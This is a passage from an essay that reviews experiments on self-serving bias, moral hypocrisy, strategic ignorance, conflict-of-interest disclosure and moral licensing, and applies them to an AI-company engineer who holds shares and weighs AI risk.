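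Over the whole experiment, the ten pairs who failed to settle had guesses $41,800 apart on average, compared with $6,562 for the 39 who settled. An early settlement benefits both sides if their guesses are within a $50,000 margin, so the typical failed pair had a deal available in the first round that each should have preferred to waiting for the judge. They may have held out for a better price until the margin was gone. Another explanation, from Thompson and Loewenstein, is that people are reluctant to accept a settlement they consider unfair even when refusing it costs them money.

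Besides asking for a list, the note told plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect and defendants that awards are often higher, so a student could have improved a guess just by taking the hint. Earlier work by the same group makes this less likely. When they told disputants about the bias without asking for a list, neither the bias nor the rate of settlement changed. Those disputants expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot.

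Other researchers had already found that people judge better when they have to argue against themselves. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reduced overconfidence by having people list reasons why their predictions might be wrong. Lord, Lepper and Preston found that instructions to "consider the opposite" removed bias in how people took in new information. All of these methods make people produce specific arguments, unlike a general warning. People can accept a warning that bias is common without changing how they judge, but it is harder for them to write down three defects in a case and then ignore them when making a guess.

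### Advocates with nothing to gain

In the motorcycle case, the person who argues a side also earns more if that side does well. Experiments on lawyers' work help separate the two influences and suggest that arguing a side can bias people even when they have no money at stake.

Engel and Glöckner asked 149 students in Bonn to imagine that they were interns working for either the prosecution or the defence. An employee was accused of stealing money from a company safe, and the file contained six pieces of evidence pointing each way. The students spent 20 minutes sketching a speech for their side. The researchers then asked them to predict how a real German court had decided the case, and offered €5 for a correct answer. By this point the students had finished their task as advocates, and only an accurate prediction could earn them anything. Even so, those who had written for the prosecution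 were 14 percentage points more likely to predict a conviction than those who had written for the defence, and they put the chance that the employee was guilty 16 points higher.

A larger reward for accuracy did not remove the bias in a second experiment. In a third, the students predicted the ruling to prepare for plea bargaining, where a biased forecast would have harmed their own side, but the bias persisted. Engel and Glöckner's explanation is that people fit the evidence into a coherent story. Once the story has formed, they give less weight to conflicting evidence and judge later information by how well it fits. The story can then remain even after the original reason for leaning one way is gone.

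This does not rule out motives altogether. Simon, Stenstrom and Read, whom Engel and Glöckner cite, asked people to investigate a case of university cheating on behalf of either the university or the student, and told them to be fair and objective. The investigators still came to want their own side to win. Taking a role may therefore be enough to make a person want a particular outcome, even without payment.

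Law students show this bias too, even though their training teaches them to see both sides of an argument. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested 391 students at two leading American law schools. In groups of three, they staged a Supreme Court argument about a real insider-trading case, with one student randomly assigned to argue for the government, one to argue for the trader and one to act as judge. Afterwards each student predicted which side would win. Half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with a fifth of those who had argued for the trader and two-fifths of the judges. Most students had learned their role no more than 40 minutes earlier, and the gap was about the same in a class that had known its roles for five days.

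In two semesters, before the students made their predictions, Spamann showed a random half of them a reminder that they had been advocates but that he now wanted their opinion as "a neutral, sober observer". Among students who learned their roles in class, the gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points with the reminder and 31 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The sample was too small to rule out a useful effect, but the reminder did not come close to removing the bias.

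These students had not yet practised law. Spamann cites a study by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues in which working lawyers' forecasts of their own cases also favoured their own side, but those lawyers may have accepted cases they already believed in. He also mentions a more successful remedy, in which Schweizer had people without legal training estimate separately each probability that a calculation needed, then showed them the combined result. This eliminated the bias their roles had produced. The engineer could do the same with her four estimates, but small convenient changes to each can shift her answer by a factor of five, so the method would work only if she estimated the parts more honestly than she would have judged the whole.

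If the findings about advocates apply to employees, the engineer could be biased even if she owned no shares. She may explain her company's position to recruits, write papers in its name or defend it at dinner, all of which are minor forms of advocacy. Giving up a financial stake may therefore leave part of the bias in place, though this is an inference from short exercises with students.

### A turn in the neutral seat

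In *From ideals to deals*, Halko and Miettinen (2017) tested whether practice in judging other people's claims helps people judge their own better. Participants in Finland played a game about dividing €12 between two people, one of whom already had €6 while the other had nothing. An equal split would leave them with €12 and €6, while giving €9 to the poorer person would leave both with €9. Two other participants, as arbitrators, each proposed a division but could not gain from it. Over three rounds, everyone switched between having a stake and being an arbitrator, without knowing in advance that they would.

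When people who had been arbitrators later split the money between themselves and someone else, their choices were further from what arbitrators thought fair than the choices of people without that experience. The researchers had expected time as an arbitrator to bring people's choices closer to this impartial ideal.

People who had just had a stake, rich or poor, were not biased towards their old position when they became arbitrators. In Konow's experiment, by contrast, students who had favoured themselves went on to favour strangers in the same position, and the bias among the would-be prosecutors in Bonn also lasted. One possible reason for the difference is that the participants in Finland never had to write a case for their side, so they had not built up a justification for it.

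### A lawsuit and a job compared

Like the student litigants, the engineer faces a large body of material with respectable arguments on both sides, and she gains if one particular side is right. She has also read much of that material since taking the job. Babcock and colleagues concede that learning one's role late can't prevent bias after a real accident, because the people involved know from the start who was hit and who was driving. But someone who hasn't yet applied to an AI company can still study the arguments before she has a side.

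For someone already in the job, there is better evidence for listing the weaknesses in her own case than for a warning or a reminder to be neutral. But she first has to work out which belief suits her. A plaintiff knows that a high award suits him, whereas the engineer could find it convenient to believe either that the danger is small or that it is large. If she lists objections to the belief that doesn't suit her, she won't have questioned the one that does.

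Both litigants in the lawsuit had to read the same 27 pages, so the researchers could rule out differences in information. The engineer, however, chooses much of what she reads and also has inside information. Each litigant faced an opponent with the opposite interest, and their bias cost them legal fees within half an hour. The engineer's colleagues mostly share her interest, and her shares will vest on the same dates whether or not her estimate of the risk is right.

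The litigants could also learn what the judge had decided. Spamann's students had no such ruling, since the Supreme Court had declined to hear the case they argued. The gap between the two sides still showed that at least one of them was biased, but not how biased any single student was. Even when there are rulings, Babcock and colleagues suspected that litigants would have to lose many times before they blamed their own judgement and not an unfair judge. The engineer may never receive even one ruling on whether she should have taken the job.

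## Batson's experiments on appearing fair while avoiding the cost

The students in the motorcycle case could disagree about a fair settlement because both sides had reasonable arguments. The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues gave people a private choice with a more obvious fair answer (*In a Very Different Voice*, 1997). They concluded that many people want to appear moral, to others or to themselves, without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. They called this motive moral hypocrisy.

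### A private choice between two tasks

The philosopher Maureen Sie (2015) describes the procedure in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*. The experimenters told each participant that she and another student, who did not in fact exist, would each do one of two tasks. One task earned raffle tickets for a $30 prize, while the other was dull and earned nothing. The participant had to decide, alone behind a closed door, who would do which. The experimenters told her that the other student would never meet her or find out that anyone had made the choice.

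In the first experiment, the instructions did not mention morality, and 16 of 20 women took the good task. Only one later said that this was moral. On a scale from 1 to 9, those who took it rated the morality of their choice at about 4.4 on average, and those who gave it away rated theirs above 8. This looks more like open selfishness than bias, since nearly all the women who took the good task admitted that they had not done the moral thing.

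In the second experiment, the researchers told 20 women that earlier participants thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance of getting the good task, and supplied a coin. Ten women flipped it, and nine of them got the good task. A fair coin would have given it to about five, and the chance of nine or more wins in ten flips is about 1 per cent (11 in 1,024). Probably about four of the women ignored an unwelcome result, misread it or flipped again until they liked it, but the experimenters could not tell which ones.

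Nine of the ten who didn't flip the coin also took the good task, so the stranger did no better when the participant flipped. But participants who took the good task after a flip rated the morality of their choice at 7.1 on average, compared with 3.6 for those who hadn't flipped. In a third experiment, participants could accept a task assignment from the experimenter, and they were more likely to accept it when it gave them the good task.

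### Misreading the coin or ignoring the standard

Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, considered two ways someone could cheat and still appear moral to herself. She could misperceive what she had done. With an ordinary coin, for example, she might flip heads before settling what heads meant, and then decide that heads favored her. Or she could see what she had done but avoid comparing it with her standard of fairness, much as Butler's spendthrift avoids looking at his finances.

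To rule out misperception, the researchers labelled the coin so that one side gave the good task to the participant and the other gave it to the stranger. The results still favoured the participants. If people were deceiving themselves, they were probably doing it by not comparing their behaviour with their moral standards. The researchers then put a mirror in the room, because earlier studies had found that people cheat less when they are made aware of themselves. With the mirror there, half of those who flipped the coin took the good task, as expected if they followed the result.

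In a further experiment, the researchers again made people self-aware but did not mention fairness before the choice. Self-awareness now led to less moral behaviour, and people adjusted their standards to fit what they had done. Four said that taking the good task themselves was the most moral choice, an answer hardly anyone had given before, and five said that no way of dividing the tasks was morally right. If this holds more widely, examining one's own conduct helps only when one already has a standard in mind. The engineer, who has no agreed rule to go by, might respond to self-examination by changing her standard rather than her conduct. However, the result comes from only about 15 students, so applying it this broadly is speculative.

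Perhaps only people who had won the coin flip honestly felt moral, and their high ratings pulled up the average for everyone who flipped. Batson, Thompson and Chen tested this in *Moral hypocrisy* (2002) by colouring the labels on the coin and watching through a gap in the paper that covered a small window. People who flipped and cheated rated the morality of their choice at 5.6 on average, compared with 3.9 for those who took the good task without flipping. The researchers also found no support for the idea that people falsified the flip because social standards were not prominent enough in their minds.

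### Whether people know that they are cheating

A participant who cheats and rates her conduct at 5.6 may believe that rating, or she may be trying to look good to the experimenter. In *Moral masquerades* (2008), Batson argued that a hypocrite can't fully reach her goal of appearing moral without self-deception, because she won't appear moral to herself if she knows that she cheated.

One way to test for self-deception is to offer people a coin flip they cannot rig. People who sincerely expect to be fair have no reason to refuse it, unlike those who plan to cheat. In *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?*, which reports three studies with 256 people in total, participants would let a coin decide how much money each person got only if they could fudge the result, which suggests they were not deceiving themselves.

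Batson's group got a different result in an unpublished experiment that Sie describes. Participants could ask the experimenter to flip the coin for them, and 80 per cent of those who wanted to use a coin did ask, which suggests that most of them meant to be fair. When mistakes on the dull task brought mild electric shocks, that figure fell to 25 per cent, and half of the participants simply took the good task. Batson and Thompson's *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* (2001) calls this overpowered integrity, meaning that people intend to be moral but give up when they see what they stand to lose. The two sets of results are hard to reconcile, and neither comes from a large study. Probably some people plan to cheat from the start and others intend to be fair until they lose the coin flip.

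### What happened in larger samples

Batson's conclusions rest on very few people. Defever (2016), in *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy*, points out that only 23 people flipped the coin in the mirror study, ten of them in front of the mirror. Defever's master's thesis is the closest thing to a direct replication of the coin study. There seems to be no large replication that uses Batson's materials and follows a plan published in advance.

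Defever consulted Batson and gave Batson's original documents, with a labelled coin, to 161 students at Michigan State University. Each student sat in a booth with no mirror, one mirror or a ring of mirrors facing inwards. Of the 81 who flipped the coin, 57 took the good task. A fair coin would produce a result this lopsided less than once in a thousand sets of 81 flips.

The mirrors made no difference. With no mirror, 68 per cent of flippers took the good task, compared with 73 per cent with one mirror and 70 per cent with the ring. Batson's mirror result may therefore have been luck. If 70 per cent of flippers take the good task with or without a mirror, five or fewer in a group of ten will do so about 15 per cent of the time.

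Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019) moved the choice online in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, with 1,151 Americans across three studies. Participants had to divide two arithmetic tasks, one taking 5 minutes and the other 20, between themselves and an anonymous partner. In two of the studies, they could flip their own coin at home and report the result.

We can estimate cheating from s, the share of flippers who end up with the better task. Half of the people who flip should win honestly. If a fraction c of the losers take the better task anyway, then s = ½ + ½c, so c = 2s − 1.

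| Study | Flipped a coin | Took the better task | Estimated share of losers who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batson, second experiment | 10 | 9 (90%) | 80% |
| Defever | 81 | 57 (70%) | 41% |
| Dong and colleagues, first study | 101 | 69 (68%) | 37% |
| Dong and colleagues, third study | 242 | 168 (69%) | 39% |

The formula assumes that everyone really flipped and that all winners kept the better task. Defever's video recordings offer a partial check, showing that 16 students lost the flip and took the better task anyway. Only 24 flippers gave the better task away, so at most 40 lost, and at least 40 per cent of those who lost cheated.

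Cheating was common in the larger samples, but only about half as common as Batson's ten flippers suggested. Most people who lost the flip seem to have accepted the result. This counts against the claim in *What's Wrong with Morality?* (2011) that there is considerable evidence for moral hypocrisy but very little for moral integrity, the motive to actually be moral. The honest losers gave something up when they could easily have lied, though the experiments can't rule out that some did so to keep a good opinion of themselves.

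One result suggests the opposite. In their second study, Dong and colleagues replaced the coin with a computerised randomiser that always gave the participant the long task, and 88 per cent of those who chose to use it started the short task instead. Participants may have doubted that the randomiser was fair. It was also more popular than the coin, so it may have attracted people who would otherwise have taken the short task openly.

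The ratings from Defever's students also only weakly support the idea that a rigged flip makes people feel moral. Students who won the flip and kept the good task rated how moral their choice was at 7.7 on average, compared with 5.1 for those who lost and took it anyway and 4.3 for those who took it without flipping. The gap between the last two groups is half the size of the one Batson found in 2002, and because only 16 students cheated on the flip, it could easily be due to chance.

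Dong and colleagues also tested whether people behave better when they think well of their own morality. In their preregistered third study, they told a random half of the participants that a personality test had placed them well above most people in morality. Of this group, 51 per cent chose either the coin or the long task, compared with 43 per cent of those told they were about average. But among participants who chose the coin, both groups reported winning about equally often. People who said being moral was important to them showed the same pattern. In the second study, praise made people who cared less about being moral more likely to take the short task openly. This fits moral licensing, the tendency to feel freer to act badly after doing something good.

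Some related research has held up less well than the coin study. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* repeated a 2007 study by Valdesolo and DeSteno, who had found that people forgive a wrong more readily when a member of their own group commits it. Two experiments with about 600 people each did not reproduce those findings, but did find other kinds of bias between groups. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (2012), a well-known study of dishonesty, is unreliable because its data were fabricated, and its journal retracted it in 2021.

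### Whether taking the good task was wrong

Sie doubts that Batson's participants did anything wrong by taking the good task. She imagines two people who both see an expensive-looking bracelet as they kneel at the same moment to help someone pick up dropped groceries. If we ignore the owner's claim, giving each of them an equal chance to keep it seems natural. But if one of them had got there first and seen the bracelet alone, she would have no duty to share her luck with the person who arrived a moment later. Sie thinks the participant could reasonably see herself as the one who got there first, since the experimenters let her choose and the other student was out of sight.

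On this view, people call flipping the coin "most moral" just as they might call it more moral to give their clothing budget to charity. They are describing an ideal, and don't believe they have broken a rule when they fall short of it. Sie concludes that calling a principle moral can strongly influence people even if they don't accept it in everyday life.

This is a good defence of the people who took the task openly, but it works less well for those who flipped the coin, lost and took the task anyway. If they thought they were entitled to it, they had no need to flip. Of the 16 students in Defever's experiment who took the task after losing the flip, 13 said the most moral approach was to use the coin or to give the good task away. The other three said the decision was not morally relevant, which is close to Sie's position. Sie accepts that some of the flippers deceived themselves, but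 she takes this as a sign of how much they cared about morality.

In *Hypocrites or Maligned Cooperative Participants?*, Fernandez-Dols, Aguilar and colleagues (2010) argue that Batson's procedure placed conflicting demands on participants and that he mistook the resulting behaviour for egoism. When they removed either demand, the apparent hypocrisy disappeared. Batson's materials do seem to conflict, since participants were told that most people consider a coin flip fairest, but also, with emphasis, that they could assign the tasks however they liked. An employee may face a similar conflict when her company tells her both to raise safety concerns and to meet a launch date, so the objection may limit what the experiments prove about motives without making them irrelevant to her.

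The stakes in the raffle were also small. Participants became more openly selfish in the version with electric shocks, which raised the stakes for both people, even though we might expect people to be more careful with a decision that could hurt someone.

### Choosing not to find out

People can also avoid a conflict between their interests and their standards by not learning whether there is one. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had participants choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In the basic version, taking $6 left another person with $1, while taking $5 left that person with $5. About three-quarters chose the even split.

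In another version, participants still knew their own payments, but a computer had randomly set the other person's. These were either the same as before or reversed, in which case taking $6 would also give the other person $5. Participants could find out which for free by clicking a button, but nearly half did not. When the other person's payments were the same as before, little more than a third of participants now chose the even split.

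Later research has confirmed that people avoid learning how their choices affect others, but inertia may partly explain why. Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, found that 45 per cent of participants stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the payments. The figure fell to 25 per cent when they had to click either way, and to 3 per cent when they had to click to stay ignorant. Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, combined experiments with more than 6,500 participants and found that 40 per cent avoided the information. Altruistic choices were about 16 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when the experimenters told them the consequences.

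This evidence is much stronger than the evidence from the coin. It would apply to the engineer if, for example, her company circulated a critical safety report and she never opened it. She could then keep her opinion of the company without distorting any evidence. Grossman's results suggest that she would be much more likely to read the report if someone put it in front of her.

### A coin flip in a career decision

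Nobody has run the coin experiment on a career decision, but the engineer could use a seemingly fair review of her job the way Batson's participants used the coin. She might ask a friend outside the industry whether she should stay, and promise to take his answer seriously. She accepts the answer if it is yes, but if it is no, she decides that he doesn't understand the company and asks someone else. Because she asked, she may feel better about staying than a colleague who never did.

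She may be sincere when she makes the promise, like the participants who asked the experimenter to flip the coin for them, and change her mind only when she works out how many unvested shares she would lose. Writing down beforehand which findings would make her resign would, like labelling the coin, make the answer harder to misread, but people with labelled coins still cheated. Letting the friend decide would be closer to having the experimenter flip the coin, though she would still have to hand in the resignation herself.

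A participant who overrides a coin flip can't claim that it was mistaken, because it carries no information about who deserves the good task. The friend's review could be wrong, so the engineer might have good reasons to reject it.

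## Experiments on advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Advisers disclose a conflict of interest when they tell the people who rely on their judgement about it. Regulators and professional bodies often turn to disclosure first. Medical societies expect doctors to name their funders when they publish research, and American auditors must report what else they sell to the companies they audit. Disclosure lets people allow for the conflict, provided that they can judge how far it has shifted the advice and that disclosing it does not make the advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, concluded that both conditions can fail.

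### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. The researchers assigned 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to be either advisers or estimators. In each of six rounds, the advisers examined a jar of coins closely and wrote down a suggested value. Each estimator received one suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and guessed its value. Only the advisers knew that every jar held between $10 and $30.

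Estimators earned more for accuracy in every condition, from $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value down to nothing for a guess more than $5 out. In the no-conflict condition, advisers were paid on the same scale, and estimators knew this. In the other two conditions, an adviser earned more the further the estimator's guess was above the true value, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. Estimators in the hidden-conflict condition did not know about this arrangement, while those in the disclosed-conflict condition read about it in large bold type just below the adviser's suggestion.

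The advisers also gave the researchers their own best estimate of how much money each jar held, and could earn up to $2 if it was accurate. The table shows averages across the six jars, which held a mean of $18.16.

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
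| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00. Estimators became more cautious, guessing an average of $6.02 below the suggestion instead of $3.35. To be no worse off than with a hidden conflict, they would have had to discount the advice by another $4.00, but they discounted it by only another $2.67, so their guesses rose by $1.33.

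With disclosure, the estimators' average guess was almost exactly the average value of the jars, yet they earned less. Their individual guesses missed by more, but errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the average. People also tend to underestimate coins in a jar, so inflated advice sometimes came closer to the truth by accident. Cain therefore recalculated the earnings as if each jar had been worth what advisers without a conflict thought it was worth. On that basis, estimators would have earned $2.42 a round with no conflict, $1.89 with a hidden one and $1.42 with a disclosed one. The more inflated advice and the larger errors are unlikely to be due to chance, but the changes in actual earnings were of borderline statistical significance.

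### Advice on house prices

A second study used a task that people were better at. It became the main study in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). In the version in Cain's dissertation, 261 people served either as estimators, who guessed what four houses in Pittsburgh had sold for, or as their advisers, who had extra information such as the prices of comparable houses. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds. Before each of the last two rounds, everyone learned the true price of the previous house, so estimators had some chance to notice exaggeration.

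The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,138, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,394. Estimators discounted the advice more after a disclosure, but their average guess still rose from $221,209 to $229,605, which could be due to chance. Their earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 a house, which is less likely to be due to chance. Feedback did not noticeably help them, though two rounds may have been too few.

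In both studies, the advisers' private estimates hardly differed whether the conflict was hidden or disclosed. In the house study, they were also similar for advisers with and without a conflict, ranging from about $200,500 to $204,000. So on average, the advisers knew they were exaggerating. This is closer to lying than to sincere bias, so the experiments are better evidence of what people tell others after a disclosure than of what they come to believe.

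Estimators may have discounted too little partly because people find it hard to ignore a number they have seen. Cain describes another experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. Before answering, they saw a figure that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from someone who wanted their answer to be artificially high, others that it came from someone who wanted a low answer, and others that it was random. None of these warnings made a significant difference, and the answers still followed the suggested figures.

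Cain warns against concluding from the coin and house studies that disclosure generally does harm. He expects it to help people who know how much to discount the advice, such as institutional investors and experienced lawyers. The engineer's friend would lack that experience, so he may know that her shares could sway her but not whether to lower her estimate of the company's benefits by a tenth or by half.

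### Why advisers might exaggerate more after a disclosure

Cain and colleagues proposed two causes. One is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser expects the listener to discount her advice and pushes it further to compensate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an estimator would guess $14 on his own and the adviser wants him to guess $18. If he moves halfway from his own figure towards hers, she has to suggest $22. If a disclosure makes him move only a quarter of the way, she has to suggest $30.

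Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, admit that exaggerating more after a disclosure may not make much logical sense, because an adviser with no scruples would exaggerate as much as possible even without one. It makes more sense if the adviser has a target. The coin-jar advisers had one, because their pay stopped rising once the guess was more than $5 too high.

The other proposed cause is moral licensing. An adviser who cares about the listener may avoid biasing her advice when he doesn't know about her incentives, but feel less obliged to do so once she has disclosed them.

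The 2011 studies tried to test separately the two causes, strategic exaggeration and licensing. Loewenstein and colleagues report that many of the advisers who changed their advice after a disclosure made it more biased, as strategic exaggeration predicts. A smaller group made it less biased because they expected listeners to dismiss anything too obviously inflated. In the test of licensing, participants judged it less unethical to mislead someone with biased advice if the adviser had first disclosed her conflict.

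Loewenstein and colleagues call this strong evidence for licensing. It is good evidence that disclosure changes how people judge biased advice, but it does not show that this change made advisers exaggerate. Researchers could test that more directly by having some advisers write a disclosure they know the listener will never read. These advisers would not expect the listener to discount their advice, so if they still exaggerated more, strategy could not be the reason.

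An adviser may also feel licensed because she thinks a listener who has been warned can look after himself, or because she thinks her own honesty has earned her some leeway. In the coin-jar experiment, the researchers decided whether advisers would disclose, so the advisers had little to feel proud of. The thought about the listener therefore seems more likely.

### Admitting a conflict in private

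Suppose the engineer writes in her diary that her shares may be affecting her judgement, or says so to a friend who has no decision to make about it. She has no reason to exaggerate strategically, because nobody will discount her advice in a way that costs her money. Of the two proposed causes, only licensing could make her judgement worse. Having admitted the conflict, she might feel that she has dealt with it and be less careful in examining her reasons for staying.

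Part of the licensing explanation also doesn't apply. The people whom advanced AI might harm haven't heard her admission, so she can't reasonably think that they have been warned and can protect themselves. She could still feel that her honesty entitles her to some leeway. This assumes that she wants nothing from her friend. If she wants his approval, she may overstate her case because she expects him to be sceptical.

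Disclosure may also make the person receiving advice less willing to disagree. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice rolls. Roll A was worth more than twice as much on average as roll B, but some advisers could win a prize only if the chooser picked B. Among choosers whose conflicted adviser recommended B, 52 per cent followed the advice when the conflict was hidden and 81 per cent did when the adviser disclosed it, even though those told of the conflict reported trusting the advice less.

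Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The burden of disclosure*, attribute this partly to choosers feeling obliged to satisfy the adviser's interest once they know about it. In *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018), the same researchers describe choosers' worry that rejecting the advice will look like distrust of the adviser. Similarly, once the engineer has mentioned her shares, her friend could find it hard to question her reasons for staying without seeming to suggest that the money has corrupted her.

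In the dice experiments, choosers were less likely to follow bad advice if they decided in private or had time to think. The engineer might therefore get a franker answer if she asked her friend to think it over and write to her later. In the last of the 2011 studies, people gave less weight to conflicted advice when they also had unconflicted advice, but only if they received both together, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was biased. So her friend might also judge her case better if he heard from someone without shares at the same time.

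### Advisers who can refuse the conflict

The advisers in these experiments could not turn down the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested what happens when they can. Each adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and learned how many were filled in, while the listener saw only nine of the dots. The first experiment, with 97 pairs, still gave advisers no choice, and disclosure backfired again. Suggestions averaged 29 dots too high when the conflict was hidden and 92 too high when advisers had to disclose it.

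In the second experiment, advisers could choose to earn $5 if the listener's guess was accurate or $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. When their choice would stay hidden, 63 per cent took the conflicted $10 option, compared with 33 per cent when they would have to disclose it. With disclosure, the average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8, and listeners' average earnings rose from $0.71 to $1.73.

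The third experiment used 248 university alumni as advisers. When the conflict would stay hidden, 39 per cent accepted it, compared with 16 per cent when they would have to disclose it and 24 per cent when they could choose whether to disclose. In that last group, everyone who refused the conflict chose to tell the listener so. Most of those who refused in either experiment gave ethical reasons, although some may also have hoped that a listener who trusted them would follow their advice.

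Among advisers who accepted the conflict, disclosure did not significantly increase exaggeration. In the second experiment, they exaggerated by an average of 99 dots without disclosure and 52 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. In the third, they exaggerated by about 145 dots either way. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that licensing works best when people can tell themselves they were honest in a situation they couldn't avoid, which is harder if they chose it. However, only 31 advisers across the two experiments accepted a conflict they had to disclose, and they may differ from those who accepted a hidden one. The comparison therefore cannot rule out that disclosure increases exaggeration.

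The engineer chose her job and accepted the shares that came with it, so in that respect she is more like these advisers than the ones in the coin-jar study. If the results carry over, a disclosure rule could help most before she signs the contract, when knowing she would have to declare her shares might lead her to ask for fewer of them or for more cash. This could work only if the company offered such a choice.

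Evidence from medicine on whether disclosure reduces conflicts is mixed. Sah and Loewenstein report that drug companies spent less on marketing, including gifts to doctors, after the District of Columbia made them disclose this spending. They could not tell whether doctors or companies caused the change. Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, cite research finding that average payments changed little under a federal disclosure law, while larger sums went to fewer doctors.

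### Professional norms, reputation and patients

Disclosure may also affect advisers by reminding them of what their profession expects. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could increase or decrease bias, depending on whether advisers thought the norm was to put themselves or their clients first. AI employees have no long-established norm of this kind for judging their own work, so we can't tell from Sah's research whether disclosure would make the engineer more or less biased.

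Concern for reputation might also keep advisers honest. Deck and Tracy tested this with 72 people, half advisers and half clients. Advisers estimated the value of two jars of coins. They earned $0.75 from every client who selected them and another $0.50 if that client then chose jar A. Clients rated their advisers from one to five stars, and later clients saw the average ratings before selecting an adviser.

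Advisers showed no bias towards jar A when clients didn't know about the bonus. If the bonus was disclosed, advisers valued the same jar at $0.52 more, on average, when it was jar A than when it was jar B. Clients given the same pair of estimates were about ten percentage points more likely to choose jar A after a disclosure. Deck and Tracy suggest that clients didn't fully appreciate what the bonus implied and may have wanted to help the adviser earn it.

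This result suggests that disclosure can backfire even when advisers have a reputation to protect, but the evidence is weak. Only 18 advisers took part in the disclosure condition, and each gave many estimates. After allowing for this, a gap of at least $0.52 would appear about 10 per cent of the time if advisers had no bias.

A randomised trial with real patients found little response to disclosure. Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021), in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, studied 1,903 patients whose doctors had each earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. Patients who received a disclosure with their appointment reminder missed or cancelled appointments at a similar rate to those who did not. According to Deck and Tracy's summary, the disclosures made patients more aware of the payments but did not change their trust in their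 doctors.

These outcomes concern patients rather than the advice doctors gave, so the trial does not test licensing or strategic exaggeration. It does suggest that a written disclosure can leave listeners' behaviour unchanged. In other settings, listeners may react too strongly. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) describes a "disclosure penalty" for advisers who give good advice but must declare a conflict. The engineer's friend could make the same mistake by dismissing a sound argument for staying because the engineer owns shares.

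### Whether the favourable experiments are realistic

Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that many of the experiments supporting disclosure made liars too easy to identify. For example, Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners received feedback and advisers could build a reputation. The advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and many gave figures outside it, so the feedback could expose them as liars. In Church and Kuang's *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (2009), a listener could choose to start sanctions, and the system then always penalised an adviser who had given bad advice. By contrast, a patient who doesn't recover usually can't tell whether the doctor was biased or the treatment simply failed.

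Cain and Banker raise a similar objection to some of Sah's work on norms. In some of her experiments, the medical advisers knew that the option they stood to gain from was clearly worse for the listener, while the financial advisers could claim to have meant well. They argue that when Sah removed this difference, she showed only that disclosure reduces deliberate lying when people are thinking of medical norms.

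Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the point about deniability is good. It applies strongly to the engineer, since nobody can prove that she didn't believe her estimate of the risk when she gave it. It weakens *Nothing to Declare* much less, since listeners there got no feedback that could expose a liar, and they benefited because many advisers refused the conflict.

Cain and Banker also argue that real conflicts of interest often cause bias that people don't intend. This is plausible, but it is also a problem for the experiments that support their position. The private estimates in the coin and house studies suggest that those advisers mostly knew they were exaggerating, and the advisers in the dot experiments knew the exact answer. The engineer has most reason to worry about unintended bias, and these experiments provide little evidence about how disclosure affects it.

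### Whether good deeds license bad ones

The best-known evidence for moral licensing comes from experiments on prejudice by Monin and Miller (2001). People who could first show that they were not prejudiced, for example by choosing a woman or a Black candidate for one job, were then more willing to favour a man or a white person for another. In one experiment, this happened even when the audience for the later opinion did not know about the earlier behaviour, which suggests that the participants had reassured themselves.

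Later researchers tested the idea with charity, cooperation, shopping and cheating. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*, combined 91 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.31, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen person who has just done a good deed will behave worse than a randomly chosen person who hasn't about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

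This average may be too high, because journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?*, used two methods to correct for this. The first uses the way effects shrink as studies get bigger to estimate what a very large study would find. It gave d = −0.05, effectively zero. The second estimates how strongly journals favour significant results and adjusts for that preference. It gave d = 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought the first figure might be too low and the second too high.

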